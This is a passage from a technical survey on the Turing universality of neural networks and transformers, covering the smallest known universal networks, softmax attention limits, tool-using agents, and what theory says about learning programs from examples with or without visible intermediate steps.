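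The correct reply depends on both symbols, so the network must combine them. The codebook cannot do this because it gives a symbol the same code whatever stands next to it. The decoder cannot contain the rules either, because it acts after the rounding and only has to turn each code back into its own symbol.

A random network combines the two codes in an arbitrary way unrelated to Turing machines. Training then searches for codes that bring the result closest to the right answer in all 1,857 cases. A codebook for 249 symbols and a halt signal contains 16,000 adjustable numbers, or 512,000 bits at 32 bits each, which is far more than the roughly 15,000 bits needed to list one reply for each rule. The information about the universal machine enters the system through the codebook, which was trained on the complete rule table.

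Two controls would help show how much each part of the system contributes to the result. One is to replace the random network with something much simpler, such as a fixed weighted sum of the two codes. The other is to scramble the replies so that the table no longer describes a universal machine. If codebooks were as easy to train for scrambled tables, the experiment would show that random networks can serve as lookup tables of this size, and the system would be universal only because someone chose a universal table.

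The finished system is universal because the codebook stays fixed and new programs are supplied in the string. Lewandowski and colleagues infer that training a language model makes it easier to program but doesn't create its computational power. The claim about programming seems right. But a controller needs so little to be universal that having this power before training is no great distinction. A person looking up the 1,857 rules in a printed copy could replace the network.

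### One token in a long text

Qiao and colleagues ask what a single transformer can do if its weights are fixed but its context window is unlimited. With fixed precision, it cannot even do arithmetic such as the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1. The positional encoding eventually repeats, so in a long enough sum the network cannot distinguish each extra stretch of terms from thousands of earlier ones. Qiao and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, adding another full period of terms changes the correct answer but not the output. Chain of thought does not help, because the network generates the same first token for both sums, then the same second token, and so on.

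Their more surprising result concerns transformers with exact arithmetic. They define sensitivity as the largest change in the output scores when one token of the input changes, other than the last. For a transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, they prove that

sensitivity ≤ C × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n

where C depends on the transformer but not on the input. The reason is the dilution of softmax attention. The attention scores in a fixed transformer stay within fixed bounds, so no token among n can get more than some constant divided by n of the weight. After one layer, then, a changed token affects position j by an amount proportional to 1/j. The next layer averages these effects over all positions, and

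(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

is about (ln n) / n. Each further layer adds another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers that reach this bound up to a constant factor, so no better general bound of this form is possible.

A fixed transformer cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length if it must choose every token with a fixed confidence, meaning that the best score always beats the second best by at least some set margin. Two long sums can differ in one digit and have different answers, so the transformer's replies to them must differ somewhere. Up to the first difference, the two texts are identical except for that digit, so the scores for the next token are nearly identical too. If the sums are long enough, the scores are too close for a different token to score highest in each text by the full margin. The same limit applies to any task in which a few symbols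 can change the answer however long the input is.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of tokens, n, goes to infinity, and for deep networks its bound becomes small only when n is enormous. With three layers, (ln n)² / n falls from 0.05 at a thousand tokens to 0.0002 at a million. With 50 layers, (ln n)^49 / n stays above 1 until the text has about 10^120 tokens. The bound therefore cannot explain why a real model makes mistakes on long documents, although dilution may still be part of the reason.

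A model that always picks the top token needs no margin. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic for every length by a fixed step-by-step method. The last layer adds a constant to each token's score. If two nearly identical inputs need different next tokens, the difference between two of these constants must lie in a very narrow interval. The interval shrinks toward zero width as inputs get longer. If the final weights follow a continuous distribution, the probability that the difference meets this requirement at every length is zero.

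This does not rule out such weights, since a mathematician could still set them exactly. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether their transformer is Turing-complete with unlimited precision and no further conditions. The theorem also limits how many different chains of thought the transformer may use for each input, so it doesn't cover a model that can solve the same problem in very many ways.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

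The universal transformers in the previous section avoid the sensitivity bound in different ways. Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and Wang use hard attention, which a longer text does not dilute. Brösamle and Eckstein use softmax but add layers as the computation gets longer, so their construction is not a single transformer.

Jiang and colleagues use softmax in a fixed transformer, and their counting method fits the bound. Attention gives each count as a fraction of the text, so a difference of one token among n appears as only 1/n. That difference is enough at any length if the arithmetic is exact and the model always picks the top token, but the confidence shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

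The Lag systems need none of these assumptions, because in each call the model reads only a fixed prompt and two symbols, however long the whole string is.

### Agents

Qiao and colleagues use the same idea to show that agents can be Turing-complete at fixed precision. Their agent has a memory, two transformers and a few simple tools. One transformer decides whether to continue, and the other carries out a single step. The tools find a short piece of the memory, replace it with a new piece and clean up the final answer.

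The memory holds the tape of the Turing machine being imitated, with the machine's state written just before the symbol under the head. The increment machine from the first section would run like this on 1011.

| Memory | Piece given to the transformer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 (carry) 1 | 1 (carry) 1 | (carry) 1 0 |
| 1 0 (carry) 1 0 | 0 (carry) 1 | (carry) 0 0 |
| 1 (carry) 0 0 0 | 1 (carry) 0 | 1 (halt) 1 |

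The memory now holds 1 (halt) 1 0 0, and a tool then removes the state, leaving 1100. A machine that takes t steps needs at most t + 1 rounds. The tools are the same for every machine, while the transformers' size and precision depend on the machine's table of rules but not on the input. One fixed agent built from a universal machine's table can therefore run any program. A single transformer can also do both jobs if a prompt specifies which one is due.

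The deciding transformer has to look for the halt state in the whole memory, however long that is. Rounding makes this possible despite the sensitivity bound, which assumes exact arithmetic, where every token keeps a little weight. At fixed precision, the weights of low-scoring tokens round to exactly zero, so the one token that matters can keep its full influence.

The tools only search and replace text, so the agent's universality does not come from a tool that can run programs. But the tools must search a memory of unlimited length, which Cui and colleagues do not allow a simple context manager to do in one step.

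Qiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. A single model had to solve each expression in one reply, with no limit on its written reasoning. In the agent, the model repeatedly chose the next operation and calculated it, while a tool put the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agent was sometimes no better, or worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

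GLM4.5-air's accuracy over all the expressions rose from 73 to 83 per cent. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as cut-off or badly formatted replies rose from 11 to 90. These expressions fit easily in a context window, so the experiment does not test universality. It suggests that models make fewer mistakes when each call covers only one small step, which is a more practical reason to split up a long computation.

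## What is the smallest neural architecture known to be universal?

Nine neurons are enough for universality if they can multiply their inputs and store numbers of unlimited length. Three on/off neurons are enough if the network repeats them along an endless row. Comparing these counts to decide which network is smaller makes little sense, because they exclude the unlimited digits stored in the first network and the endless copies of the neurons in the second.

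Researchers usually count neurons, but they could also count the signals that one connection multiplies together, the bits of precision, the neurons that hold values other than 0 or 1, the tokens in a window, or the symbols needed to write down the program. Reducing one of these often increases another, but not always. Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 network, for example, was both far smaller and far faster than their 1991 network, which had nearly 100,000 neurons. They note that the 1991 network was exponentially slow because it stored the tape in unary, which represents the number n with n marks.

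### Networks that only add

The networks of Siegelmann and Sontag have first-order connections, so each neuron adds up weighted inputs and never multiplies one input by another. Their universal network used 886 neurons, but smaller ones soon followed. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon needed 96 neurons in 1994, and Indyk needed 25 in 1995, according to *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999). These smaller networks still need unlimited precision.

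In 1996, Heikki Hyötyniemi published a particularly compact way to translate programs into neural networks. Each line of a program adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is not zero. The network has one neuron for each counter and one for each line. A line's neuron outputs 1 while that line is active. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, with no upper limit.

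Only the jumps need anything more. Suppose that the neuron N belongs to a line that tests the counter V. One helper neuron copies N, and another computes

max(0, N − V)

which is 1 only if the line is active and the counter is 0. The second helper activates the next line of the program. The first helper minus the second activates the line to jump to. A program with three counters and ten lines, four of them jumps, therefore takes 3 + 10 + 8 = 21 neurons.

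The weights are simple and there are no fractions, but the counters must hold enormous whole numbers. The network is small because it encodes the whole tape in these numbers. A tape of 100 binary digits needs a counter that can reach about 10^30, and the program can change it only by one at a time.

Chung and Siegelmann describe their 40-neuron network as the smallest Turing-complete recurrent network to date, although the networks with 25 and nine neurons were already over twenty years old. The 40 neurons simulate a small universal machine, so T steps of the original program can take on the order of T^6 updates. Chung and Siegelmann also show that a network with fixed precision can do the same work faster, in about T log T updates, if the number of neurons may grow without limit.

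In *Implementation of universal computation via small recurrent finite precision neural networks*, Hobbs and Siegelmann (2015) built a network from 52 neurons of fixed precision. It is equivalent to a universal Turing machine with bounded memory, so it is a finite automaton and not universal. Chung and Siegelmann nevertheless list it as Turing-complete.

### Nine neurons that multiply

Siegelmann and Margenstern reduced the number of neurons to nine by letting neurons multiply values and by simulating a tag system instead of a Turing machine.

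A tag system rewrites a string of letters. At each step it notes the first letter, deletes the first two letters and appends the replacement text listed for the letter it noted. In their example, the text for a is b, the text for b is bc, and the system halts when c comes first. Starting from bbb, it runs as follows:

bbb → bbc → cbc

A tag system must delete at least two letters per step to be universal, because Hao Wang proved in 1963 that a procedure can always decide whether a tag system halts if it deletes only one letter per step.

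The network stores its string as a queue, using two neurons, W and L. W holds the string as a base-4 fraction whose digits are all 1 or 3. The letter a is written as 13, b as 113 and c as 1113, so the starting string bbb gives W = 0.113113113 in base 4. To remove the first digit, the network multiplies W by 4 and subtracts the digit. To add a digit at the end, it needs to know where the string ends, so L holds 4^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of digits in the string. The network then appends the digit d by adding d × L/4 to W. For example, if the string is the single letter b, W is 23/64 and L is 1/64. Appending a 1 adds 1/256, which makes W 93/256.

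A third neuron, K, holds the list of replacement texts as a number in base 6, where the digit 5 separates the entries. Each step of the tag system has three stages:

1. The network removes the first letter from W. For each 1 in the letter's code, it also moves on by one entry in K, so the right replacement text is at the front of K when the letter is gone.
2. It moves that text from K to the back of W, digit by digit.
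3. It deletes the second letter from W and reloads the full list into K.

Each of the other six neurons is either on or off. Two record the current stage, three detect the ends of letters and entries, and one signals that the system has halted.

The network uses multiplication only to switch terms on and off. In every product, at most one factor can be a fraction, and the others are 0 or 1. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a first-order network can do this switching without multiplying, but it then needs extra neurons to hold the alternatives before it adds them up. With multiplication, one neuron's formula can contain all the alternatives for W.

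The same nine neurons can run any tag system, because the list of replacement texts is a constant in the weights, and changing that constant changes the program. The count of nine therefore excludes the program, which can be long. The hundredth letter of the alphabet, for example, takes 101 digits each time it appears. For a universal tag system, the constant stays fixed and each new program is part of the initial string.

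Siegelmann and Margenstern caution that tag systems are much slower than Turing machines and that their result concerns only universality. At the time, the known method for simulating a Turing machine with a tag system was exponentially slow. Woods and Neary showed in 2006 that the slowdown need only be polynomial. The nine-neuron network needs a bounded number of updates for each step of a given tag system, so it too can simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown.

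### What high-order connections save

A second-order connection multiplies two signals before applying its weight, and a third-order connection multiplies three. In a second-order recurrent network, neuron i computes

zᵢ ← σ(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ zⱼ xₖ + bᵢ)

where the z's are the neurons' previous outputs and the x's are inputs. Take a network that must tell whether it has read an even or odd number of a's, in a string of a's and b's. It can have one neuron for each state, "even" and "odd", with the update

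- even ← odd × a + even × b
- odd ← even × a + odd × b

where a and b are 1 if that letter has just arrived and 0 otherwise. Each product is one entry in the automaton's table of rules. A first-order network would need extra neurons to detect combinations such as "odd, and an a has arrived".

Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) calculate in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* that a second-order network needs 101 neurons, and a first-order network 14,111, to simulate an automaton with 100 states and 70 input symbols. But the first-order network uses neurons to record the automaton's rules, while the second-order network uses connections, which a neuron count leaves out. The second-order network has room for 100 × 100 × 70 = 700,000 weights between its state neurons, and 7,000 of them must be set to 1 to record the rules.

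The number of possible weights grows quickly with order. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (2023), from the same group, also describes a network of 12 neurons with weights of order 25. If each of the 25 indices ranged over 12 neurons, a full table of weights would have 12^25 (about 10^27) entries. Most could be zero, but someone would still have to specify which ones are not. By comparison, 40 first-order neurons have at most 1,600 connections.

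### Records that leave out the tape

According to the introduction and conclusion of Mali and colleagues' first paper, its second-order network is universal with 11 neurons of unlimited precision. The network uses m + n + 1 neurons to simulate a Turing machine with m symbols and n states, so the universal machine with 4 symbols and 6 states takes 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. An earlier theorem in the paper gives the formula as m + 2n + 1, which yields 17.

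In the proof, however, every neuron has two indices, one of which is a position on the tape. Each position has its own column of neurons, connected to the columns on either side, and the neuron that is close to 1 shows what is there. The figure of 11 neurons therefore appears to be per tape cell. A tape of 100 cells would take 1,100 neurons, and an unlimited tape would take an unlimited number. The proof would then not need unlimited precision, since all the values are close to 0 or 1.

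The paper's running times are also inconsistent. It claims that the 11-neuron network works in real time, meaning that simulating T steps of a machine takes a number of updates proportional to T, but its formal statement about 11 neurons gives T². For the universal machine itself, the paper gives a slowdown of T^6 in one sentence and T² in the theorem that follows. T^6 is the safer figure, because Neary and Woods give it for that machine and the network can't be faster than the machine it imitates step by step. A network built for one particular machine can work in real time, but then its size depends on that machine and it isn't universal.

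The claim about third-order connections has the same problems. According to the abstract, 13 neurons of bounded precision can simulate any Turing machine in real time, but the formal result gives T^6. The network represents the machine's configuration in a table indexed by the cell, its symbol, the controller's state and the head's position. With 100 cells, 4 symbols, and 7 states including a halting state, this table has 100 × 4 × 7 × 100 = 280,000 entries. So here, too, the network seems to grow with the tape. Mali and colleagues also mention a universal network with only six neurons. Their formal statement requires unlimited precision for it, but in the conclusion they call the neurons bounded.

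The 12-neuron network has no recurrent connections, so it makes a fixed number of calculations and stops. To run a program of any length, something outside the network has to store the result and feed it back in, and the count of 12 neurons doesn't include that part.

The lowest neuron count for bounded precision is seven, in Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, an earlier version of the work on self-correcting stacks described above. The seven neurons make up only the controller, and the memory is a separate structure that grows as needed. In the paper's automata, each controller state has its own neuron, and connections multiply the state, the input and the symbol on top of the stack. To recognize balanced parentheses, the controller needs only two states, "acceptable" and "rejected".

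Fewer than seven neurons may be enough if the tape is outside the network and connections can multiply signals. Yurii Rogozhin found a universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols. A single on/off neuron could hold its state, and second-order connections from the 18 possible symbols could update it. Something would still have to produce the signals that write symbols and move the head, and the total depends on whether those signals are counted as neurons.

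### How many neurons must hold more than a bit?

Counting only the analog neurons, which can output any rational number between 0 and 1, gives a much clearer result. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021) starts with first-order networks of any finite number of on/off neurons and adds analog neurons one at a time. All the weights are rational.

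| Analog neurons | What the networks can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly what finite automata can do |
| 1 | some tasks beyond any automaton with one stack, but not matching 0's with 1's |
| 2 | everything a deterministic automaton with one stack can do |
| 3 or more | everything a Turing machine can do |

A network with one analog neuron can recognise certain sets of strings that are too complicated for an automaton with a stack, yet it cannot recognise a run of 0's followed by equally many 1's. Šíma proved that this holds even if the weights can be arbitrary real numbers.

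The difficulty is that the update rule always multiplies the analog neuron's previous value by the same weight. If that weight is 1/4, the neuron can push symbols onto a stack, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, but it cannot multiply by 4 to pop them. If the weight is 1, the neuron can count 0s by adding a fixed amount for each one, but it reaches its upper limit of 1 after a fixed number of steps. A second analog neuron gives the value another route with different weights, so the network can shrink the value on one route and enlarge it on the other.

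Šíma's 2021 paper shows that a network with one analog neuron also fails at every other task that a deterministic stack automaton can do and a finite automaton cannot, such as checking whether parentheses balance. The proof shows that recognising equal runs is the simplest of these tasks, in the sense that a finite automaton could do it by using a device that solves any one of the others. If a network with one analog neuron could solve one of the others, such a network could also imitate this whole procedure and recognise equal runs, which is impossible. This wider result assumes that the network takes at most a fixed number of updates between input symbols.

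A network with three analog neurons can simulate any Turing machine in time proportional to the machine's running time. Adding a fourth gives no further benefit. Šíma leaves open whether two are enough, so the minimum for this kind of network is either two or three. The nine-neuron network also has three analog neurons, but unlike Šíma's networks, it relies on multiplication.

All three analog neurons need unlimited precision, because with a fixed number of digits the network would be a finite automaton again.

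### Rule 110: three neurons, repeated forever

An infinite number of on/off neurons can also replace the analog neurons. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) traces this idea to Turing, who suggested in 1948 that a large enough network of simple logical units could behave like a universal machine with limited memory. An infinite network counts as small only if it has a short description, which a cellular automaton provides.

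A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all follow the same rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under Rule 110, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell or its right neighbour is 1, unless all three cells are 1.

Three threshold neurons per cell can carry out this rule. Call the values of the left, centre and right cells l, c and r.

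- A fires if c + r is at least 1.
- B fires if l + c + r is at least 3.
- The output neuron fires if A − B is at least 1.

The table checks all eight cases.

| Left, centre, right | A | B | Output | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
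| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Read from top to bottom, the last column is 01101110, which is 110 in binary and gives the rule its name. The output neuron holds the cell's value, and the A and B neurons of the cell and its neighbours read it at the next update. One step of Rule 110 therefore takes two updates. Every weight is 1 or −1, and no neuron has more than three inputs. From a single 1, the row develops like this:

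00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010

One threshold neuron per cell would not be enough. It would have to fire for 110 and 001, so the weighted sums for these two cases would add up to at least twice the threshold. It would also have to stay off for 111 and 000, so those two sums would add up to less than twice the threshold. But each pair uses every weight exactly once, so the two totals are equal, which is a contradiction. Two neurons per cell would be enough if the output neuron also received the earlier cell values directly. It would then fire if c + r − 2B is at least 1, and A would be unnecessary.

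Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, in a paper published in 2004. The proof uses small disturbances that travel along the row and change in predictable ways when they collide. They travel over a background that repeats every 14 cells:

00010011011111

Applying the rule to this background gives the same pattern, shifted four cells to the left. The disturbances are places where the pattern breaks. Cook arranged them so that their collisions simulate a kind of tag system.

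The endless row must therefore start with a repeating pattern, not with zeros. On one side of the data, the pattern contains the tag system's replacement texts, repeated forever so that a fresh copy arrives whenever the computation needs one. On the other side, it sends regular timing signals. The program is thus repeated endlessly where an ordinary Turing machine would have blank tape. Cook's proof does not apply to a row that is all zeros outside some finite stretch.

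If a finite row runs out of space, it needs more cells, each with the same three neurons and connections and set to the next value in the pattern. Adding them is nearly as simple as adding blank tape, and no neuron has to become more precise. But changing the program means changing the pattern in all the cells yet to be added.

Cook's construction was exponentially slow because it relied on the tag systems known at the time. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. The exponential slowdown came from the encoding, so removing it required no change to the three neurons.

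### The records side by side

The table shows what each architecture's count includes and omits. The last column shows whether the designers intended the architecture to learn from examples. The table also includes a language model that runs a Lag system, where the small number is the window of two symbols.

| Architecture | Size by its own measure | Signals multiplied | Where the unlimited memory is | What the size leaves out | Designed to learn? |
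|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indyk | 25 neurons | 1 | digits inside neurons | precision | no |
| Chung and Siegelmann, unbounded | 40 neurons | 1 | digits inside neurons | precision | no |
| Chung and Siegelmann, bounded | 54 neurons | 1 | two growing stacks | the stacks | no |
| Siegelmann and Margenstern | 9 neurons | several | digits inside neurons | precision, and a program stored in one weight | no |
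| Šíma | 3 analog neurons | 1 | digits inside neurons | precision and all on/off neurons | no |
| Mali and colleagues, second-order | 11 neurons | 2 | apparently one column per tape cell | the number of columns | yes |
| Mali and colleagues, third-order | 13 neurons | 3 | apparently a table that grows with the tape | the size of the table | yes |
| Stogin, Mali and Giles | 7 neurons | 3 | a separate memory | the memory | yes |
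| Rule 110 | 3 neurons per cell | 1 | an endless row | the number of cells and the repeating pattern | no |
| Language model with a Lag system | window of 2 symbols | many | a string outside the window | the model's weights and over 1,800 rules | yes, but not for this |

The smallest fixed network known to be universal without outside memory has nine neurons if its connections can multiply values and 25 if they cannot. If every neuron must have fixed precision, the memory has to grow by some other means. Of the designs that do this, Rule 110 has the simplest repeating part.

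Most of these designers calculated the weights by hand, except in the high-order networks, whose smooth functions allow training by gradient methods. Mali and colleagues trained an eight-neuron version of their third-order network to recognise properly nested brackets, using 5,000 strings of up to 52 symbols. It correctly classified 99.4 per cent of strings between 501 and 1,000 symbols long, compared with 65 per cent for a neural Turing machine. Such training takes a lot of computation because the number of possible weights rises quickly with the order of the connections. Matching brackets also requires only a single stack, so it is a much simpler task than running a universal machine. For the 13-neuron network that does run one, Mali and colleagues derived the weights from the machine's table of rules.

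## What can be proved about learning programs from examples?

A designer who already knew the program calculated the weights for nearly all the universal networks described so far. A learner has only examples, and it can fail in two ways. Other weights may fit the examples as well as the right ones do. Or the examples may be enough to identify the right weights, but finding them may take impossibly long. Most theorems about learning programs solve only one of these problems.

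### Parity

Parity functions are easy to represent but hard to learn by gradient descent. Each one depends on a fixed set of positions in a string of n bits, which the learner isn't told. The function outputs 1 if the string has an odd number of 1's in those positions, and 0 otherwise. To compute it, a network only has to store one bit and flip it at each 1 in a chosen position.

The secret positions are also easy to work out. With three bits, suppose the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0. The first example shows that exactly one of positions 1 and 2 is in the secret set. The third shows that the set has an even number of positions, so it must include position 3. The second then rules out position 2, which leaves 1 and 3. Row reduction, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret set for any n and needs a number of examples only proportional to n.

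Parity is hard for gradient descent because the method relies on small improvements, and there are almost none to find. On random strings, every wrong set of positions gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it differs from the secret set by a single position, so you can't tell from the error whether a guess is close. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites earlier proofs that variants of gradient descent need on the order of 2^n steps in some settings, which is about 10^15 for 50 bits.

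A different network can change this. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) proves that for any training algorithm that always halts, a designer can extend a network so that gradient descent reproduces the algorithm's weights. The first training step copies the correct answers into the extension, and later steps simulate a Turing machine running the algorithm. If the extension implemented row reduction, gradient descent would learn parity. But the designer must already know the algorithm, and Welper does not intend the construction for practical use.

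### Limits for every learner

Any finite set of examples fits many programs. If every example of adding one has at most 20 digits, the examples fit both the increment machine and a machine that stops carrying after the twentieth digit. To choose between them, a learner needs some preference, such as one for shorter programs.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into an ideal learner. It gives every program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, with programs encoded so that the weights add up to at most 1. It then discards every program that contradicts the data and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. If a program of L bits generates the data, it always keeps its weight of 2^−L, so the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the correct bits is always at least 2^−L. The probabilities it gives to wrong bits therefore add up to at most L ln 2, or about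 0.69L, however long the sequence. For a program of 1,000 bits, this limit is about 693.

No computer can run this learner, because discarding a program requires determining whether it will ever output the next bit, and a procedure that could always do this would solve the halting problem. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but no procedure can always determine how accurate they are. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that even finding one short program with a small error is uncomputable.

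A time limit removes this obstacle. The learner can run every program up to a certain size for a limited number of steps and keep the one that does best. Leonid Levin described a similar search in 1973. The remaining difficulty is the number of programs. Joshi and colleagues consider Turing machines that read 0, 1 or a blank and write 0 or 1. With S states there are (6S)^(3S) possible rule tables, or about 10^88 for 15 states.

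There are too many candidates to test them all, but surprisingly few examples would be enough to choose among them. A program that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs has at most a 0.99^m chance of passing m random tests. With about 20,600 tests, there is a 99 per cent chance that every such program among the 10^88 candidates will fail at least one. Any program that passes every test is then very likely to be at least 99 per cent accurate, however many steps it runs for. But this guarantee covers only new inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests only use numbers of up to 20 digits, the program may not carry correctly in longer ones.

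### Matching every short learning algorithm

Row reduction learns parity without an exhaustive search, but if secure encryption is possible, no efficient method can learn every efficient program from examples. An encryption program with a secret key runs fast, and a learner that could predict its output from examples would break it. In 2022, Goel, Kakade and colleagues therefore set a lower target in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, designing a network that learns nearly as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a program of some fixed size can carry out. Row reduction is one such algorithm, so the network can learn parity.

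The network has a memory grid, with one row per training example, and a small filter that is itself a five-layer network.

1. Gradient descent goes through the examples once and stores each in its own row.
2. When a new input arrives, the network treats the grid as the tape of a Turing machine that holds the examples and the input. It applies the same filter to every 3 × 3 patch of the grid, then repeats this many times. The head moves only one cell at a time, so a small patch contains everything that determines a cell's next value.
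3. If the filter has the right weights, these repetitions carry out the learning algorithm and produce its answer for the new input.

The training procedure picks the filter's weights at random from a small set of values, restarts many times with new picks, and keeps the version that does best on a separate set of examples. This random search finds the algorithm. Gradient descent never changes the filter and only records the data, much like Eliashberg's robot.

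The size of the filter depends on the number of states in the learning algorithm's program but not on the number or length of the examples. More or longer examples therefore don't require more restarts, which is why the theorem can guarantee learning in polynomial time. But the constant number of restarts is enormous. For a program with ten states, the filter has about three million weights. If each had ten possible values, the chance of picking one particular filter would be 1 in 10^3,000,000. Other filters might also work, but the proof doesn't count them. Joshi and colleagues' format allows only about 10^53 rule tables with ten states, so a direct search would be far shorter, though still impossible. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large to be meaningful in practice.

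### Weights that examples can determine

Universality proofs often use weights so exact that a tiny change would make the network fail, and a finite set of examples may not determine weights that precisely. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) looked for networks that simulate Turing machines even with small errors in every weight.

In a simplified example of the method, each layer in a chain of 100 multiplies its input by a weight of 1, and a final output above 0.5 counts as "yes". With an initial input of 1, reducing every weight by 3 per cent lowers the output from 1 to 0.97^100, or about 0.05, which changes the answer to "no". If each layer also rounds its result, so that anything above 2/3 becomes 1 and anything below 1/3 becomes 0, every weight can be off by almost a third without changing the answer.

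Wei and colleagues used this kind of rounding to build a transformer that simulates Turing machines with k states for up to T steps. The number of examples needed to determine its weights grows only polynomially with k, the size of the tape alphabet and log T, so doubling the running time adds few examples. They estimate that for earlier constructions, the number would grow at least in proportion to T. Each example contains only an input and a yes-or-no answer, without intermediate steps.

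The theorem assumes that training finds the weights that minimise a special error measure, one that rewards tolerance to changes. Wei and colleagues say that minimising it exactly is computationally intractable, and they leave open whether gradient descent would find suitable weights. Their transformer also needs more layers for longer computations.

### What visible steps make easier

If the training data include the intermediate steps, finding the weights can become easy. The simplest example is XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which a single threshold neuron cannot compute. But such a neuron can compute AND, and if the result appears as an extra token, another threshold neuron can compute XOR by firing when

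x₁ + x₂ − 2 × AND ≥ 1

When both results are visible in the training data, the learner has two easy problems instead of one hard one.

Malach extended this idea to every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently. A circuit of threshold gates can compute any such function. If the training texts list the output of every gate in order, the learner sees each gate's inputs and correct output, so it can learn each gate separately with standard methods. For parity on n bits, a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n is enough.

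Malach also showed that leaving out steps makes learning harder. Suppose each intermediate token is the parity of k earlier bits. Combining 100 bits this way takes 99 tokens if k is 2, but only 25 if k is 5. However, the learner has to discover which bits each token combines, and 100 bits contain 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five.

Malach's predictor uses separate weights for each position in the text, so longer computations need more weights and more examples. Joshi and colleagues instead required the same rule at every step, as in a language model. For Turing machines, the learner trains on a log of steps like the one in Pérez and colleagues' proof and fills in the rule table directly from it. The earlier tokens determine which entry to fill in, and the next token gives its contents.

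For example, one run of the increment machine on 1011 supplies the rules for 1 and 0. The rule for a blank is used only when every digit is 1, which happens for about one in half a million random 20-digit binary numbers. The learner may therefore never see that rule, in which case it will fail on 111 even though it is right almost every time.

This is close to Eliashberg's learning by recording, but it comes with a proof of how many examples are needed. For a machine with S states and any given accuracy, that number is proportional to S log S and doesn't depend on how long the machine runs. The computing time is polynomial in the length of the runs.

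### One neuron, applied repeatedly

Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that a single threshold neuron can simulate any circuit of threshold gates if it can read its own earlier outputs and the input is first recoded in a fixed way. At each step, the neuron computes a weighted sum of the most recent tokens and appends a 0 or 1 to the text.

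The neuron has one weight for each distance back in the text and uses the same weights at every step, so two pairs of gates the same distance apart would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates so that every pair is a different distance apart. For instance, if the gates are at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6, the distances between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

For a circuit with s gates, the neuron takes on the order of s² steps, while the 2025 construction by Joshi and colleagues could take exponentially more steps for deep circuits. The neuron can therefore simulate Turing machines efficiently, but it isn't universal, because it needs more weights for longer computations: roughly a million for a thousand machine steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With any fixed number of weights, it reads only that many recent bits, so its memory is finite.

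When the steps are visible, each token gives one linear inequality for the weights. The weighted sum must be at least zero if the next token is 1 and below zero if it is 0. Linear programming can solve these inequalities to find suitable weights in polynomial time. If only the final answers are visible, Magen and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn these neurons in general, assuming that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The main benefit of visible steps here is therefore that they reduce the computation needed for learning.

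### How many examples do the steps save?

Showing the intermediate steps can also reduce the number of examples needed to learn a rule. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) use a rule based on an infinite sequence of bits that the learner doesn't know. If the text so far is the beginning of that sequence, the rule outputs the next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. An example can reveal up to T new bits of the sequence if it shows all T steps, but at most one if it shows only the final answer.

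The general bounds depend on how varied the possible rules are. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues showed that when the examples don't show the steps, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to d × T but no faster. Hanneke and colleagues found that nearly every rate of growth between constant and proportional to T occurs for some set of rules. They also proved that the number doesn't depend on T when the steps are visible.

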